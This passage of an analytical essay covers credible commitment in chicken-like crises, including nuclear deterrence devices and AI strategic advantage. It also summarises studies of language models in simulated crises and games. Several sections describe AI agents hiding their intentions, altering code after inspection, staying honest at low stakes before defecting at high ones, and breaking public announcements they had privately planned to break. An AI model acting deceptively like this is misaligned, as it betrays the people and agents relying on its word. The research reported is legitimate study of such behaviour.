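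Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested another justification in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) and found that the political penalty for backing down was smaller when the president said the decision was in America's interest. In *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), Lin-Greenberg argued that leaders can also reduce the penalty by carrying out a substitute policy. The substitute resembles Schelling's fringe benefits because it gives the audience something to weigh against the broken promise.

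Researchers disagree about what the public punishes when a leader backs down. Levy and colleagues found that people who disapproved of inconsistency worried mainly about whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes an experiment in which the impression that the leader was incompetent accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The answer affects which excuse an opponent should offer the leader. Arguing that the leader never promised to fight over this issue should help if voters dislike inconsistency. If they dislike incompetence, new information would be a better excuse, because that argument may make the leader look muddled.

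Sometimes the public doesn't want the leader to carry out the threat. Clark, in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay the tariffs. A trading partner facing such a threat may only need to inform American consumers of what the tariffs would cost them.

These experiments may exaggerate how much the public punishes leaders for backing down. Brutger, who studied whether compromise softens the public's reaction, notes that respondents read about the threat and the retreat within minutes of each other, which makes punishment especially likely. In a real crisis, weeks may pass and other news may come in between.

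Most of this research tests explanations that leaders give for their own behaviour. People might trust an excuse less if it came from the adversary. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, tested more directly whether a state can make it easier for its opponent to back down. He identified three ways: making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, and framing the issue in terms of norms. In his experiments, these strategies could reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the damage people thought it would do to the country's reputation. According to the paper's appendix, the American experiment used Tomz's scenario of one country invading another.

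A counterthreat looks especially useful in chicken, where B needs A to believe that B will go straight and needs A's penalty for swerving to be low. It may help with both if it makes A's retreat look prudent to A's own supporters. But it also raises B's own penalty for swerving, so if A's penalty stays above 9, the counterthreat may cause a crash.

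## When such attacks are realistic

To undermine A's commitment, B needs an advantage that suits the attack. B must be able to reach its target, such as a telephone line, a bond or the person who holds the bond, in time. B also needs a way to avoid the crash if the attack only partly succeeds.

B can use a much less reliable attack if it can still swerve after the attack fails. If B has to drive on without knowing whether the attack has worked, it must work about 82% of the time to be better than giving way, just as when B races to commit first. If B can see the result for certain and swerves whenever the attack has failed, any attack that doesn't itself lower B's payoff is worth trying, because failure leaves B with the same -1 as giving way. Now suppose that B's check is imperfect but B acts on it anyway, and that A swerves whenever the attack works. An attack with an even chance of working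 is then worthwhile if the check is right more than 80% of the time. An attack that works only one time in five is still worthwhile if the check is right more than about 95% of the time.

| Attack | What B needs | Latest useful moment | A's best defence | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the signal | Control of the channels, and a way to let A know | Before A commits | Several independent signals | A commits unseen, and B may drive into a crash |
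| Raise the price of committing | Influence over lenders, insurers or the law | Before A commits | Arranging the commitment early, from several sources | B gives way and loses what it spent |
| Lower the price of backing down | Access to whoever holds the penalty | While A can still turn | A physical device, or a penalty that nobody can waive | B gives way if it notices the failure, and crashes if it doesn't |
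| Act first | Speed, and a signal that A will see | While A still has time to stop | Committing earlier | Neither driver can turn, and they crash |
| Act below the threshold | Knowledge of what A will tolerate | At any time | Clear triggers and small punishments | B sets off the response it was trying to avoid |

Attacks are most dangerous when they remove B's own steering wheel or keep B from learning that A's has gone.

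### Devices that nobody can change

A's simplest defence is to remove its own ability to back down, so that B can't make it do so. A driver in a game of chicken does this by throwing out the steering wheel. But if B doesn't see this and keeps driving straight, the driver can't swerve to avoid a crash.

A might hide a spare steering wheel in case B fails to yield. Suppose there is a 5% chance of that happening for reasons unrelated to the spare. Without a spare, A's expected payoff is 0.45. With one, A can swerve if B keeps coming, which raises A's expected payoff to 0.9 as long as B doesn't know about the spare. If B finds out, B goes straight and A gets -1. The spare is therefore worth having only if the chance of discovery is below about 24%, or about 4.5% if B would fail to yield only 1% of the time. A more capable B is more likely to find the spare, so it can push even a cautious A towards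 the most dangerous kind of commitment, in which A has no way to swerve.

An automatic device takes the decision away from A, so B can't frighten or persuade A into changing it. The best-known example is Dead Hand, a Soviet nuclear control system built during the Cold War. Leskelä writes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger such systems, with very little human action needed. If so, an enemy could not have prevented retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders or persuading them not to retaliate. Yet the Soviet government told outsiders little about the system, and a device can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it, as with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

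*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Michael Horowitz and others suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they leave people less control.

The same lack of control is dangerous when the device fires by mistake. Leskelä notes that nuclear deterrence has led to mistaken near-launches, some caused by unusual weather. If nobody had been able to override the device, such a mistake would have ended in a launch. Even a small error rate matters if the device stays in place for long. A device with a 0.5% chance of firing by mistake each year has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 40 years. Choosing the right trigger also requires understanding the other side well, which is harder when that side is more capable.

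An automatic penalty can still include a way to stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted in time to keep them lifted. The burden was therefore on whoever wanted to stop the penalty. Such an emergency stop reduces the danger from a false alarm, but it also gives a powerful state something to attack.

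### Fooling the trigger

An opponent that can't alter a device may still be able to deceive it. Patell and Guest consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, which they call active shields. The enemy would want to hide its attack from the sensors to keep the weapons locked, while the owner might want to fake an attack to unlock them for a first strike.

Another possible device destroys or locks some of A's most valuable assets if A strikes first. B would then want to fake a first strike by A. B can often hide an event by jamming a signal, which may be easier than forging a message with valid authentication. But when a device relies on radar or seismic readings, creating a false reading may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real event. A's choice of device should therefore depend on whether B is better at hiding events or faking them.

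Simple triggers are harder to fool. A device that detects a first strike has to interpret a complicated event, whereas a missile that shuts down when it crosses a given border only has to measure its position. Patell and Guest think the two sides would also find it easier to agree on a simple trigger. With a complicated one, each side has a reason to argue for conditions that it privately knows how to fake.

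However, if the trigger is precise, the opponent knows exactly how far it can go. If A's device reacts only when B's car is more than a metre over the centre line, B can safely take 99 centimetres. A can deter these smaller incursions with smaller punishments or an occasional random reaction, but each addition can also go off by mistake.

A can protect the signal by sending it through several channels. Missing signals helps B only if B misses more than about 18% of them. If B can block any one channel half the time, B misses 25% of signals with two independent channels and 12.5% with three, so three are enough. This works only if the channels are independent, and three telephones on the same exchange are no better than one if B controls the exchange.

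### Delegates

A can also hand the decision to someone else. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market, regardless of profits. A rival gains nothing by showing this manager that a price war would lose money.

B's natural response is to appeal directly to A. The arrangement works only if B believes that A can't replace the delegate or give it new instructions, so A must first make its commitment not to interfere credible. If the delegate is as complicated as A, its intentions may be just as hard to verify. Leskelä suggests training an AI delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But someone still has to carry out the result, and that probably requires a more capable agent, whose intentions are again hard to verify.

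Putting the delegate out of reach removes most of B's opportunities to attack, but it also prevents A from changing the delegate's instructions. The delegate will carry them out even if B offers a compromise that A would gladly accept, or if it turns out that B never learned of the commitment.

### Whether AI systems could commit more credibly than people

Kokotajlo suggested that an AI system might bind itself simply by altering its own code. Leskelä asks whether anyone else would have good reason to believe that it had. Leskelä defines an agent as good at committing if it can give others an accurate picture of what it will do.

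The most direct way for an AI agent to make a precommitment credible would be to let other agents read its code. But AI systems produced by machine learning may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Independently trained systems might even be worse than people at making themselves believed, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also points out that an agent may be able to change its code after the inspection.

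AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read. Leskelä thinks that early systems could therefore be poor at making commitments, even if they are better than people at most other things, and that their successors could commit well. Even a transparent agent could cheat by changing something in its surroundings before the inspection. In a game of chicken, A might pay a friend to drag A's car off the road at the last moment, and then invite B to search the car.

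If A is much more capable than B, A may be able to hide its intentions, and B may then distrust even a sincere commitment. If B is much more capable, it may see through A's bluffs but also recognise when A is sincere. That recognition helps a sincere A, as it does against Brams's omniscient driver.

Agents that can't read one another might jointly build a far more capable system to check their promises. It is unclear how capable it would have to be. Leskelä notes that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet people, with billions each, still mostly can't explain how its nervous system works. The checking system would also have to keep growing as the agents did, and might take more resources than their agreements were worth. A less demanding option is for agents to vouch for one another, so that two agents with no reason to trust each other can make a deal through a third that both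 trust.

Most of these methods require some effort from the agent receiving the promise or threat. An agent that stands to gain from a promise has a reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat can decline. Leskelä therefore expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Like the bargainers in Poulsen's experiment who openly chose not to look at a demand, a target that declines runs the risk that the other side has committed anyway.

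Leskelä makes an exception for crude automatic devices, which suit destructive threats and are easy to understand. Such a device is enough to commit a player in Chicken. Two AI systems that could never verify a complicated contract might still be able to show each other that they can't back down, as a driver does by removing the steering wheel.

Repeated dealings don't solve the problem either. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to keep its word while the stakes are low, whether or not it intends to keep it when the stakes are high. Its record of honesty in small matters is therefore weak evidence of how it will act in large ones.

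### Learning to commit by consent

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained simple AI agents to negotiate joint commitments. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan is binding only if every agent commits. If even one refuses, they are all free to act as they like.

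In one experiment, agents that could propose joint plans and commit to them played the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual cooperation gave each agent -1 and mutual defection gave each -2. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They also learned to reject plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected, so an opponent couldn't exploit them by proposing one.

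In another game, one agent could gain 2 while the other lost 1, and no single round let both gain. The agents learned to take turns when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, and each averaged 0.5 per round instead of 0. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents agreed on joint plans more than 99% of the time.

The study did not include chicken, but under its rules driver A could no longer win by committing first, because a plan in which A goes straight and B swerves would need B's consent. If the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, both would gain by agreeing to swerve, since each would get 0 instead of -0.1. A driver who expected to win would refuse. The agents in the study could not undermine an agreement, because the software that ran the game enforced it. Outside a simulation, someone would have to build and protect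 that enforcer, and a driver who could still throw away the steering wheel could ignore it.

### When one side is far stronger

An opponent might become so strong that it no longer fears the crash. Suppose B has some chance of stopping A's car before impact, in which case B wins. If a crash has a payoff of -10 for B, B should drive on when that chance is above 82%. If the payoff is -1,000, the chance has to be above 99.8%. Deterrence can therefore survive a large gap in power, provided the weaker side could still do enormous damage if the stronger side failed to stop it completely.

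Some writers think a country far ahead in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way on everything that matters indefinitely. Patell and Guest consider it unclear whether this is possible. The country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

Rivals might still act on the fear. A country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack before that happens. The stronger side may therefore want to bind itself not to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

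In their formal model, much as in chicken, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to it, a penalty of 60 won't restrain it. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from calming its rivals and would be willing to spend just as much.

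Penalties also matter less to a country as it grows more powerful. A sum that looks huge today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a country that no longer needs allies has less reason to care about its reputation. Intentions may change as well, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative suggestions is that the United States keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force. To prevent that, the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

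Even weapons with built-in limits would not reassure rivals who suspected that the United States was secretly building others without such limits. In cases like this, the party that made the commitment is the one best able to undermine it. Greater capability helps the United States attack a rival's commitments but also makes its own harder to believe.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very hard to achieve if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which rivals are unsure. Reducing rivals' fear modestly might then be enough to prevent a war, and the reduction might have to last only until they caught up. But a country that becomes good at binding itself may invite demands for other commitments. Schelling's North faced the same danger, because East could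 exploit his power to commit.

### What language models have done in tests

Researchers have begun to put language models into crises and games of this kind, mostly in experiments where the models are free to break what they announce. The largest crisis study is Payne's, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions did not have to match signals. Now and then, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

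Threats seldom worked. Payne could observe the response to 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, alerts and strikes. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. Eight of the options involved some concession, the equivalent of swerving in chicken, and no model chose any of them during the tournament.

No model had a way to lock itself into an action, so opponents had no binding commitments to undermine. The models mostly ignored threats or answered them with larger ones. The closest thing to an attack was exploiting an opponent's expectations. At the lower levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. Leskelä warns about this pattern, in which honesty at low stakes is weak evidence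 of how an agent will behave at high ones.

GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. In one crisis, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation or just changed its behaviour as the deadline approached.

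Credible threats could also make matters worse. Two copies of Claude whose threats were credible to each other reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other but played for 40 turns. This seems to be because Claude was credible about escalating, while GPT-5.2 was credible about holding back.

With only 21 games, these results could depend heavily on the scenarios. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. Gemini described unpredictability as a useful strategy in 29% of its turns, but Payne had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing its role.

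*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests chicken more directly. It turns risks from AI into short stories with the structure of well-known games. In 379 chicken stories, 15 models played against copies of themselves. On average, they reached an outcome with the highest possible combined payoff 77% of the time, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Cobben and colleagues then added agreements to the stories for six of the models. Both sides crashed in 6% of cases without an agreement, in 26% when they exchanged non-binding messages, and in 38% when the story described a binding contract. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. Since the contract existed only in the text, a model could still break it.

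These models were exploiting a promise to yield rather than undermining a threat to hold firm. Both reasoned correctly that going straight is the best response to a driver who will swerve, but each relied on a promise that the other was about to break. In the running example, where a crash has a payoff of -10, a 38% crash rate would lower each driver's average payoff by 3.8.

Models also differ in how often they do what they announce. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play ten rounds of several games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all five were copies of the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. In the cases with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

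The game most like chicken was the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% of its announcements there, but none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Breaking an announcement wasn't always hostile. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama models announced they would order expensive meals, then ordered cheap ones, which left them all better off.

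When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A commitment can therefore fail without any attack, because an AI opponent doesn't treat it as binding.

A driver also can't safely assume that such an opponent will respect a commitment just because its predecessors did. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most took few risks, which would make them likely to swerve if they behaved the same way in chicken. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.
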